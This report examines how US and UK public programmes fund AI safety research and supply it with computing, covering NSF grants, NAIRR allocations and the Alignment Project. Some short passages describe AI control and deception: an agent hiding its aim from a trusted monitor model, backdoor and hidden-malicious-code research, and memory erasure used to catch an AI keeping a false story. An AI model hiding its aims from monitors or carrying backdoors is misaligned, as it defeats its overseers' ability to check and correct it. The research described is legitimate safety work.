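In late 2023 NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. At least three must have been Synergy projects, because nine Foundation awards and two Synergy awards would total at most $10.2 million. Eight Foundation awards and three Synergy awards at their maximums would total $10.9 million, though other combinations are possible.

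| Subject | Institutions | What the project set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and similar machines | Princeton | Monitor robots and self-driving cars, and intervene when necessary |
| Vehicles, robots and similar machines | Illinois Urbana-Champaign; South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| Vehicles, robots and similar machines | Virginia | Find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails |
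| Vehicles, robots and similar machines | Nebraska-Lincoln; Augusta University Research Institute | Assess the safety of autonomous systems from end to end |
| Vehicles, robots and similar machines | Pennsylvania; Berkeley | Balance safety against the need to gather data in unknown environments |
| Power systems | Virginia Tech; Berkeley | Stress-test learning-enabled power systems for rare events |
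| Reinforcement learning | Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Give safety guarantees for distributional reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Build a reinforcement learning framework with mathematical and experimental guarantees |
| Generative models | Harvard | Develop theoretical assurances and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |
| Generative models | UCLA; Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Verify and enforce safety constraints on AI-generated sequences |
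| Machine learning in general | Wisconsin-Madison | Detect data unlike the data a model learned from |

Eight of the 11 projects concern physical machines, power systems or reinforcement learning, and two concern generative models. Counting the Pennsylvania–Berkeley project among the eight is a judgement. NSF's summary of the project mentions no particular machine, but its Pennsylvania members belong to the GRASP robotics laboratory, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). The project was in the Foundation category. The other Pennsylvania project was a Synergy award, according to a companion article by Mallon.

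The Illinois–South Carolina team is adapting a design called Simplex to systems that learn. Illinois's department of mechanical science and engineering says the system will keep cars and aircraft safe by switching between controllers. In a conventional Simplex design, a high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time. If a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave a set of states known to be safe, it hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the high-performance one.

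Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project has "conformal" in its title, which presumably refers to conformal prediction, a way to attach a reliable margin of error to almost any model. If a robot has estimated its distance from an obstacle 99 times, the team can measure the error in each estimate and rank the errors from smallest to largest. The next error will be no larger than the 95th with a probability of at least 95%, so the robot can keep that much extra distance from obstacles. The method works however complicated the neural network is, but the next estimate must be made under the same conditions as the first 99. If those were all made in clear weather, the method might fail in fog.

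The Michigan-led project tackles a different weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that ordinary methods choose the action with the best average result. Distributional methods estimate the full range of an action's possible results. Risky overtaking may look good on average if it usually saves ten seconds and very occasionally causes a crash, but a system that considers the full range can reject it because of the possible crash.

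Two projects concentrate on finding and measuring failures. In the CRASH project, the Virginia team searches for realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then changes the software so that the same failure doesn't happen again. Its full title refers to "adversarial scenarios", but this was compatible with NSF's exclusion because the adversary is part of the test, not a real attacker. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a summary of the Nebraska–Augusta project, describes both yes-or-no and numerical judgements of safety. It lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as hazards.

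The two projects on generative models are the closest to what most people in the field consider alignment research. Harvard's researchers planned deployment methods with theoretical assurances that a system would behave as intended. The UCLA–Illinois team planned algorithms to assess AI programs in various scenarios, and NSF listed aligning AI systems with human values among the expected benefits. Wisconsin's work on unusual data could also help, since a language model that detects an unfamiliar question could decline to answer instead of guessing.

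Some of the ideas for physical machines may also carry over to AI agents. Researchers have proposed arrangements much like Simplex, in which a weaker but more trusted model monitors a stronger one and stops suspicious actions. But the monitor has to judge what the agent is trying to do, rather than measure something physical like a car's distance to a wall. The agent may be clever enough to hide its aim, and any guarantee that depends on the monitor is only as reliable as the monitor's judgement.

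Most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls) or formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving what software will do), according to the workshop report. Their backgrounds help explain which subjects the programme funded. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether few alignment researchers applied or many applied and were rejected.

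### The second round

NSF had planned to spend another $10 million on the second round. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois Urbana-Champaign received one of the awards, $800,000 for work on large language models. The article appeared in September 2024, eight months after the second deadline.

Zhao and Zhang want to replace some of the human judgement in safety testing with measures that a computer can calculate. People often label a model's answers as safe or unsafe, but this takes time and the labellers disagree. They proposed measuring inconsistency and false statements using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that compares two distributions by the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other. For example, a tester could compare a model's answers to two versions of the same question. A large distance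 would suggest that the wording had changed the substance of the answers.

Their plan addresses whether a model recognises unfamiliar situations, whether it gives logically consistent answers in similar contexts, and whether its responses serve the user's objectives without false or misleading information. They call the third part "alignment safety". They intend to fine-tune open-weight models to correct the faults they find, and plan to use repeated prompting for closed models. Their definition of alignment is narrower than some because it covers a model's answers but not any hidden aims.

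Two other second-round awards run from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers. At Purdue University, Tianyi Zhang is testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. At Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis is combining learning systems that use an explicit model of their surroundings with systems that learn directly from experience. He draws on control theory, formal methods and the coordination of multiple autonomous systems, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. Like most of the first round, both projects are closer to robotics than to language models.

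It is too early to judge the programme by its final results, because first-round Synergy projects could run until late 2027. Grant holders gave talks and presented posters at the 2025 workshop. NSF requires every team to write a public report on its outcomes within 120 days after its grant ends, so the Purdue and Georgia Tech reports are due by late January 2028.

### Could an award pay for large experiments?

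The solicitation has no separate provision for computing, such as cloud credits or supercomputer time. It doesn't forbid renting GPUs with grant money, but a team that did so could employ fewer people. Reviewers had to consider whether applicants already had adequate resources, at their own institution or through collaborators, which gave an advantage to those with access to a good cluster.

As an illustration, an $800,000 award might pay for about $86,000 of computing. A university takes part of each grant for indirect costs (buildings and administration), normally calculated as a percentage of the money spent on the research itself. At an assumed rate of 55%, every $100 of research costs $155, so the award leaves about $516,000 for research. If the team spends a sixth of that on computing, the remaining $430,000 comes to about $143,000 a year for three years, which might support two doctoral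 students and a small part of a professor's salary.

| | Foundation award | Synergy award |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | $800,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Indirect costs at 55% | $284,000 | $532,000 |
| Left for research | $516,000 | $968,000 |
| One-sixth for computing | $86,000 | $161,000 |
| H100-hours at $2.75 | 31,000 | 59,000 |
| H100-hours at $6.62 | 13,000 | 24,000 |

The last row uses the SemiAnalysis composite price for the second half of 2023, when NSF announced the first awards. A team that spent its computing money straight away would have got less than half as much computing as one that waited until 2025. Applicants writing budgets in early 2023 could not have known this.

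At $2.75 per hour, the Foundation team's $86,000 would pay for slightly more than one H100 running continuously for three years. That is plenty for evaluations, fine-tuning and most work on the internals of small models. It would pay for more than 3,500 fine-tuning jobs at $24 each. The team could instead pre-train two models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, one altered and one as a control, but would have nothing left for failed runs or repeats. The money would not cover the 43,000 GPU-hours in the earlier example of reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model.

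A Synergy award doesn't change this much. The comparison of nine 7-billion-parameter models would cost about $970,000, including failed and trial runs. This is almost exactly what remains of the largest possible award after indirect costs, so the team would have no money left to pay anyone.

The first round cost less than training the 70-billion-parameter example once, which would take about $12.2 million at the same hourly price. If all 11 teams had spent a sixth of their research money on computing, together they could have bought about 426,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of what that run would need.

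These estimates depend on the indirect rate and on how a team gets its machines. Federal rules generally exempt large equipment purchases and student tuition from indirect costs, so a real project might keep somewhat more than $516,000. The exemption also favours buying over renting. If a university charges the full 55% on cloud services, $86,000 of rented computing uses $133,000 of the grant. Exempt hardware at the same price uses only $86,000, but that isn't enough for a small group to buy a cluster.

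The rate has been in dispute. NSF introduced a 15% rate for indirect costs in May 2025, which would leave about $696,000 of an $800,000 award for research. The February 2026 federal spending law kept the rates that research agencies had already negotiated with universities, according to The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion article mainly about medical research. A rate near 55% therefore remains realistic for many large universities. A lower rate would leave more money for GPUs, but the university would have to pay for the building and electricity some other way.

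NSF wanted general principles and methods and never promised large amounts of computing, so it would be unfair to call the programme a failure because it couldn't pay for large training runs. A mathematician can prove a theorem about a backup controller without a cluster, and a team can test such a controller on a small vehicle. Researchers could also apply separately for computer time through public schemes such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. For most of the 11 first-round projects, another doctoral student would probably have been more useful than another 30,000 GPU-hours.

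The reply is weaker for generative models. NSF asked for methods that would apply to state-of-the-art systems, and told applicants to consider how well their methods would scale. A team can develop a safety measure on a small open-weight model, but it needs a large one to find out whether the measure still works, so an $800,000 award could pay for developing a method much more easily than for testing it convincingly. The workshop participants similarly criticised interpretability research because current studies are sometimes limited to toy examples.

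### After the second round

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived and names no successor. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a federal programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack, led by the defence research agency DARPA in collaboration with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan itself provided no money. A DARPA programme might also differ considerably from NSF's, since DARPA managers usually set specific technical goals and NSF mostly lets researchers propose their own.

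The workshop in Pennsylvania had already drawn up a broader agenda than the original solicitation. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models, partly to balance the many control theorists among the grant holders. One of the four discussion groups dealt with attacks and defences, which the programme had excluded. It recommended more work on corrupted training data in robots and tool-using AI agents, on groups of interacting agents, and on models that reason at length before answering. Participants also asked for shared resources, mainly benchmarks, competitions and simulators, which cost far less than large training runs.

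The workshop report also argues that safety research is a good use of public money because companies struggle to profit from safety and so give it less priority. Many of the participants depend on federal grants, which gave them an interest in making this argument. It is strongest for work with no immediate product, such as a theory of when a guarantee remains valid under new conditions.

Any new programme would have to compete for funds at a difficult time for NSF. According to Allen and Taufer, the agency's total funding held steady in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but its new grants fell by about 20% and the share of proposals it funded dropped from 26% to 19%. The rate for research projects alone may differ, because NSF also counts fellowships, conferences and equipment grants as competitive awards.

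Lower success rates also waste more of researchers' time. NSF estimated in the 2023 solicitation that a proposal takes an average of 120 hours. Applicants therefore collectively spend about 460 hours per award at a 26% success rate, and about 630 hours, or nearly 16 working weeks, at 19%. A small team might reasonably decide that $86,000 of computing isn't worth the effort and choose an experiment that needs no grant.

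New grants fell again in fiscal 2026. Nine days before the year ended, NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its awards (Quinn 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen Lele 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Nature*, gives a forecast of about 6,100 new grants for the year, which is 30% fewer than in 2025, 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average, and the lowest number in more than 40 years.

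The main cause was that $1 billion of NSF's $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that its core grant programmes couldn't use. An anonymous NSF employee told *Nature* that most of this money was for a new initiative on major research challenges in fields including AI and advanced materials. Some of it could therefore reach AI researchers, though not necessarily for work on safety.

NSF has also started to pay for most new grants in full up front. A three-year, $800,000 grant paid in annual instalments would take about $267,000 from the first year's budget, but one paid up front takes the whole $800,000. The agency can therefore start fewer projects in the short term, even if it spends the same amount. An NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards. These could suit expensive experiments better than an $800,000 grant does, if NSF lets researchers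 spend the extra money on computing.

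## What computing does the US government give researchers directly?

American research agencies usually fund research and computers separately. A research grant pays mainly for people. Universities and national laboratories own the supercomputers, which they build and run with other federal awards. Researchers apply for free hours on these machines, and AI researchers do so mainly through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners.

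### Winning both money and machine time

Free computing hours can save a university team more than their market price, because its grant would otherwise have to cover both the rent and the indirect costs charged on it.

But the team has to write a second application for a different audience. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, warns that a NAIRR request "is not a typical research proposal" and lists grant-style language among the common reasons for rejection.

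A team must also use its NAIRR hours within 12 months, whereas an NSF safety grant lasted up to three or four years. A team with a three-year grant therefore needs at least three allocations to run experiments throughout, and can't be sure of getting the second and third when it hires a doctoral student.

*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the NAIRR pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way. That suggests a success rate of up to 58%, or somewhat more if some requests were still undecided. NSF funded 19% of grant proposals that fiscal year. If the two decisions were independent, a team that needed both a grant and computing time would have about an 11% chance of getting them. The true figure is probably higher, because NAIRR's reviewers look for signs that other experts have already approved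 the science, and a grant is one. This also puts teams without a grant at a disadvantage, even though NAIRR doesn't require one.

### Who supplies the pilot

Much of NAIRR's computing comes from machines NSF had already paid for. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael et al., 2026) lists five systems with H100-class chips, with 1,360 GPUs in all. The last two columns below give the estimated time each system would take to pre-train the two example models if one team used the whole machine.

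| System | Location | H100-class GPUs | 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas | 608 | 2 days | 10 months |
| DeltaAI | Illinois | 456 | 3 days | 13 months |
| Expanse AI | San Diego | 136 | 9 days | 3.7 years |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh | 80 | 15 days | 6.3 years |
| Anvil AI | Purdue | 80 | 15 days | 6.3 years |

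Running all five machines nonstop for a year would provide about 11.9 million GPU-hours, worth about $33 million at $2.75 per GPU-hour. NAIRR shares these machines with researchers from every other science. The pilot also offers about 870 A100s (the previous generation of Nvidia's data-centre GPU), older chips, and experimental hardware from companies such as Cerebras and Groq.

Private partners provide cloud computing, software and access to models. They include Anthropic and OpenAI, so a safety researcher can ask the government for credits to test those companies' models. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it is contributing a million H100-hours. That is enough to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model about 34 times, but less than a quarter of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs.

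These contributions are voluntary and can stop. Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause" in January 2026, and Michael and Middelkoop had done the same in September 2025.

### How a team applies

An applicant describes the project in no more than three pages. According to Michael and Middelkoop, the description covers the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing and storage, the technical help the team will need, and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each request in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful projects to machines, and may change the amount or type of computing. Teams get a decision within three months, and successful teams get access one to three weeks later.

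The companies sit on the matching committee, so they can normally see applicants' proposals. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their requests hidden from the private partners. A team that wants credits to test a company's own model doesn't have that option, which is awkward if it is looking for faults that the company would rather not publicise.

Reviewers pay close attention to the arithmetic. One example in the guide is a request for 18,000 node-hours, or 72,000 GPU-hours, since each node (one machine) has four GPUs. It cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each, but doesn't state how many the new project involves. In another example, rated excellent in the guide, the team measured one training run at 500 hours on an A100 and planned 200 runs. They requested 50,000 GPU-hours on A100s and planned to do the rest of the work on another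 type of chip. By the team's measurements, an H100 is about twice as fast as an A100, so the A100 request equals roughly 25,000 H100-hours, or $69,000 of rented computing.

Applicants must also show that they have worked at a similar scale before. This prevents waste, but it is hard on groups that are applying because they have never had a large machine. NAIRR now offers a smaller start-up allocation for such cases, which lasts up to three months on a single system. The application requires only an online form and an optional one-page document, and review takes no more than two weeks.

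Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though non-citizens can use most of the machines. Universities and non-profits qualify, and some companies may too. Applicants cannot use a personal email address, so an independent researcher would have to join an eligible organisation first.

Teams must make their results public in return for the free computing. This is reasonable for most science, but some safety researchers might prefer to share certain findings selectively, such as a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards.

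### How large the allocations are

The pilot publishes each project's title and award, but suppliers measure their contributions in different units (GPU-hours, node-hours, tokens or dollars), so a typical award is hard to calculate. Industry and the Department of Energy have helped supply the largest computing awards, according to Antypas. A first-year lesson listed in her slides is that groups may have to form consortia to get computing at the largest scales.

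Nvidia gives some projects at least four DGX machines for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a brief summary of an Nvidia post. At the usual eight GPUs per machine, that minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours. Together with the guide's examples, this suggests that a well-prepared NAIRR team can hope for tens of thousands of GPU-hours, about as much as a Foundation team could buy with a sixth of its research money. A team that won both a NAIRR allocation and a Foundation grant could double its computing or hire another student.

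The Department of Energy can give far more to a single project. Its INCITE programme allocates time on the country's largest scientific supercomputers, and in 2026 it gave one physics project 470,000 node-hours on Frontier, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026), which runs the machine. Each Frontier node has four AMD accelerators with about 40% of an H100's peak speed, so the award is equivalent to roughly 730,000 H100-hours. That much compute is worth $2 million, more than the largest NSF safety grant, but it would cover only a sixth of the 70-billion-parameter run. INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates, but applicants generally need software that already works on thousands of chips at once, and few alignment researchers have had the chance to develop any.

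### How much has gone to AI safety

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, with a deadline of 1 March 2024, gave priority to work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" over other subjects, according to an NSF bulletin. The call's instructions list research aims that include testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, defending them against attack, and ensuring that they follow societal values and "safety guarantees". Projects had to finish within six months, which suited evaluations and fine-tuning better than a long series of training runs.

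The first round supported 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on the Department of Energy's, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Some studied the safety and security of language models. The call put safety first, but it also supported a good deal of other science, including projects that used AI to map damage to permafrost or identify agricultural pests (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024).

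The emphasis on safety soon weakened. By May 2024, safety was grouped with reliability, security and privacy as one of five subject areas, and the others included cancer treatment and manufacturing, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The current list doesn't use the word "safety". Its first item combines AI methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust". An alignment project can still fit under that heading, but it now competes with a much wider range of proposals.

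The pilot has supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts more than 800 research projects, presumably leaving out the educators. Neither figure separates out safety research, and any count of it would depend on how it is defined. For example, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette on whether an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert hidden malicious code while its output appeared normal. Another team, at the University of Washington, studied how to remove "backdoors", hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Some people would call both projects computer security, but they are also close to the alignment problem of detecting a model that behaves well only until a particular cue appears.

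### The operations centre

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. Two university supercomputer centres will run it, one in San Diego as the leader and one in Texas as its partner. The operations centre will provide a single national website for requests, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and gradually take over functions from the pilot, which had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

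The centre may not spend its award on renting GPUs, though $7 million a year would rent about 290 H100s continuously at $2.75 an hour each. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals numbered NSF 25-546, bars the centre from carrying out research projects, buying or operating the hardware on which researchers do their work, or holding competitions to select and fund new suppliers. The centre may run minor supporting equipment, such as the servers that connect users to that hardware.

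The award should make existing computing easier to use. A support engineer who corrects a team's settings might save it more computing hours than it could win in a second application. But the centre can't relieve a shortage of chips, so any growth in NAIRR's capacity has to come from other federal awards or the private partners.

NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. Continued funding also depends on NAIRR's priorities and the money available.

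### The bill to authorise NAIRR

No law establishes NAIRR. A federal task force recommended it in 2023, and an executive order by President Biden led to the pilot. President Trump revoked the order, but NSF kept the pilot going, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later supported a permanent version.

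The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law and require it to offer computing, "structured access" to AI models, curated data and places to test AI systems. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker reintroduced the act in 2026 as S.4441, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer have a companion bill, H.R.2385. The act has sponsors from both parties in each chamber and support from several industry groups. Congress had not passed it by September, when MeriTalk noted that the NAIRR pilot still lacked permanent status.

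Passing the bill would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself pay for any GPUs. Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and provides the money in another, and getting the money would be difficult while NSF is making its fewest new grants in decades.

### ACCESS

Researchers can also request many of the same NSF machines through ACCESS, an older programme that serves every field of science. It has had users at more than 2,000 institutions, according to Allen and Taufer, although most of the use comes from leading research universities.

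ACCESS requires more paperwork for larger requests. A modest request needs at most a one-page description, and the programme approves most requests in under 24 hours, according to ACCESS (2026). Medium-sized requests need three pages and a panel review, and the largest need ten pages. Graduate students can apply for their dissertation work with a letter from an adviser (ACCESS, *Prepare Requests*).

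An ACCESS project can last as long as the grant behind it, according to slides in *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025). This avoids the mismatch between grant length and computing access that NAIRR's 12-month limit creates. An alignment team should probably start with ACCESS, measure how long one experiment takes there, and then use those measurements to apply to NAIRR.

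The NSF award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. The machines are funded separately and would remain, but someone would have to take over receiving and judging requests. The operations centre may not suit this role, because its award covers AI and ACCESS also serves chemists and astronomers who may not use any. NSF is also building a much larger facility, led by the Texas centre, at a total cost of about $457 million. Antypas said in 2025 that it should open in fiscal 2027.

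### The regional hubs

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme to fund up to ten State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, with at most one per state or group of states. Each hub would receive $4 million to $12 million over five years. Proposals were due on 4 November, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026).

As with the operations centre, very little of this money is for chips. NSF will pay each hub to coordinate its members, train staff and develop courses. The universities, state governments, companies and charities in the hub have to provide the computers. Even if NSF let the largest hub spend its whole award on renting H100s, the hub could run only about 100 of them for the five years.

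Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in the NSF announcement that regional partners would create computing on a scale that "no individual stakeholder, and no federal program, could achieve alone". The plan could work well if a state and its companies respond to $10 million of federal money by contributing $100 million. It seems less promising in places with few wealthy companies or donors, which tend to have the least computing now. The programme has no particular focus on safety, so an alignment group would benefit mainly by belonging to a university in a successful hub.

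### What NSF expects to afford

In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, told a public meeting that there would be capabilities "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". She thought the agency should instead give a wide range of researchers access to the level below, because that creates more room for new and disruptive ideas, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. But she added that researchers have to stay within "shooting distance" of the top, or they will have no way to take an idea from a first test to full scale.

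Her argument applies to much of alignment research. Many useful methods begin as experiments on small models that need little compute, and a hundred groups with 25,000 GPU-hours each will probably try a wider variety of methods than one group with 2.5 million. The argument applies less well to research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models.

Her condition is also hard to meet. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has recently been growing at a rate of about elevenfold every two years. If that continues, a public supercomputer will fall far behind the leading companies' data centres well before it wears out.

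### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF funds the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, a service that lets researchers study the internal calculations of large open-weight models without each team needing its own large machine. Antypas describes it as a way to "probe and alter" the internals of models with a trillion parameters.

The weights of such a model occupy about two terabytes at two bytes each, so loading it takes at least 25 H100s. If 50 research groups each loaded their own copy, they would need 1,250 GPUs, nearly every H100-class chip in the table above. The service instead runs a shared copy on a cluster. A researcher sends it a short program specifying which activations to record or change, and the cluster runs the program while the model processes a prompt, then returns the results to the researcher's computer. Somebody with a laptop can then do work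 that would ordinarily require white-box access to a large machine, such as suppressing a suspected "deception" signal and checking whether the model's answers change.

According to NSF, the service uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, the Illinois system with 456 GPUs. It draws on the same limited pool as everyone else, but sharing a model uses that pool much more efficiently. Its main limitation for alignment research is that it depends on developers releasing their weights. It also does little for a team that wants to change how a model learns, since pre-training altered versions takes the same number of GPU-hours regardless of who hosts the finished model.

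## How does the UK-led Alignment Project combine grants with computing?

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes one application for both grants and computing, whereas an American research team normally applies to a different body for each. Successful teams can receive £50,000 to £1 million, credits for cloud computing or for companies' models, and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

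The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its public backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also took part. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and several charities and investors joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million.

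Even the original £15 million, about $20 million, was a lot for this field. Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet. ARIA's own Safeguarded AI programme was much larger, at £59 million.

### One application for money and machines

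Applicants begin with an expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows up to 500 words for the research problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. This takes far less work than a full NSF proposal, which matters because most applicants are turned down.

Each shortlisted team then spends three or four weeks on a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an adviser the institute assigns. The sponsor comments on the methods and helps match the budget to the research, but does not sit on the panel that judges the proposal. The sponsor can catch a mistake in the GPU-hours before the reviewers see it, whereas the same mistake could get a NAIRR application rejected.

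The funders tailor the package for each successful project to its length, the type of organisation the team belongs to and the equipment it needs. A theorist might receive only a salary, while another team might receive salaries and credits for training models. Awarding money and computing together means that a team doesn't win a grant without the computer time to use it, but an unsuccessful applicant gets neither.

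Teams can also spend their cash grants on computing, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). They cannot buy equipment intended mainly for use after the project ends, so a university couldn't use the money to build a permanent cluster. Projects should generally last six months to two years, or four to six months if the institute funds them directly.

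The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones. A large university can cover the bills in the meantime, but a small non-profit may struggle, especially if it has to pay part of a GPU contract in advance. The fund will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. Cloud credits largely avoid the problem because the team doesn't have to pay for the computing upfront.

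### Who can apply

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* invites researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide", while NSF's safety programme accepted only US universities and non-profits. The lead applicant still needs an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the whole project. The institute usually pairs independent researchers with an organisation that can receive and manage the money. Doctoral students can work on a project but can't lead one unless their university employs them. People changing careers are less likely to succeed if they have no record of similar work.

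Companies may receive equity investment from the fund's private partners instead of a grant. That could suit a start-up that sells tools for testing models. It is less promising for a company whose research would benefit everyone but produce nothing to sell.

### What £5 million of Amazon credits buys

At launch, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. The fund also has a computing budget with other providers, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists API credits among the benefits. Teams can request dedicated hardware if their work raises security concerns.

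AWS charges $5.97 per H100-hour for reserved capacity, or about £4.46 at $1.34 to the pound. At that price, £5 million buys about 1.1 million GPU-hours. The table shows how much of this total some of the earlier example experiments would use.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost in AWS credits | Share of £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large fine-tuning attack from *Deep Ignorance* | 9 | £40 | Less than 0.001% |
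| One pre-training run: 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 29,500 | £132,000 | 3% |
| One reinforcement learning run on a 70-billion-parameter model | 43,000 | £192,000 | 4% |
| Nine 7-billion-parameter runs, plus failed and trial runs | 354,000 | £1.6 million | 32% |
| One pre-training run: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | £19.6 million | 390% |

The credits can therefore support a great deal of fine-tuning and a few serious pre-training experiments, but not a single run at the largest scale in the table. Cash would buy more computing, since the same 1.1 million GPU-hours would cost about £2.3 million at $2.75 per hour. The credits probably cost Amazon less than £5 million to provide, because its prices include a profit margin.

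If the credits were divided equally among 60 projects, each project would get £83,000, enough for about 19,000 GPU-hours. That is slightly more than it took to pre-train one *Deep Ignorance* model. An equal division would be wasteful, though, because a mathematician may need no GPUs. If only 15 projects needed the credits, each could have about 75,000 GPU-hours, more than most NAIRR teams can expect.

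The UK government also has large machines of its own, including Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU similar to an H100. At full capacity, it could deliver the 1.1 million GPU-hours in less than nine days, and could pre-train the 70-billion-parameter model in about five weeks. Cloud credits on the scale of Amazon's gift could not cover that. But Isambard-AI would have to stop all its other work, whereas Amazon's credits take no computing time from researchers in other fields. In its guidance, the Alignment Project promises applicants computing from AWS, not hours on Isambard-AI.

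### The first round

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with 19% at NSF in fiscal 2025. Of the shortlisted applications, 59% were funded, so most unsuccessful applicants wrote only the short first form. The winners came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

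It is unclear how much money the 60 projects received. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that £27 million was available in total and that another round would follow. It later said on its website that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The safest reading is that the partners raised £27 million in total and that the first 60 awards may have added up to less. The total may also include some of the computing credits, in which case the teams received less cash.

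If the 60 projects did share the full £27 million, the average award was £450,000 (about $600,000), or about $300,000 a year over two years. NSF's first 11 safety projects averaged $990,000, or between $250,000 and $330,000 a year over three or four years. The two programmes would then have given each team a similar amount per year, but the Alignment Project would have funded far more teams for a shorter time.

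### Theory and large experiments

The awards cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, where much of the research needs little computing. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues, for instance, are using economic theory to study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control, and they can work out much of this with equations. Part of their project concerns memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do with a person. An overseer might ask a system the same question twice and erase its memory in between, so that it couldn't deliberately keep a false story consistent.

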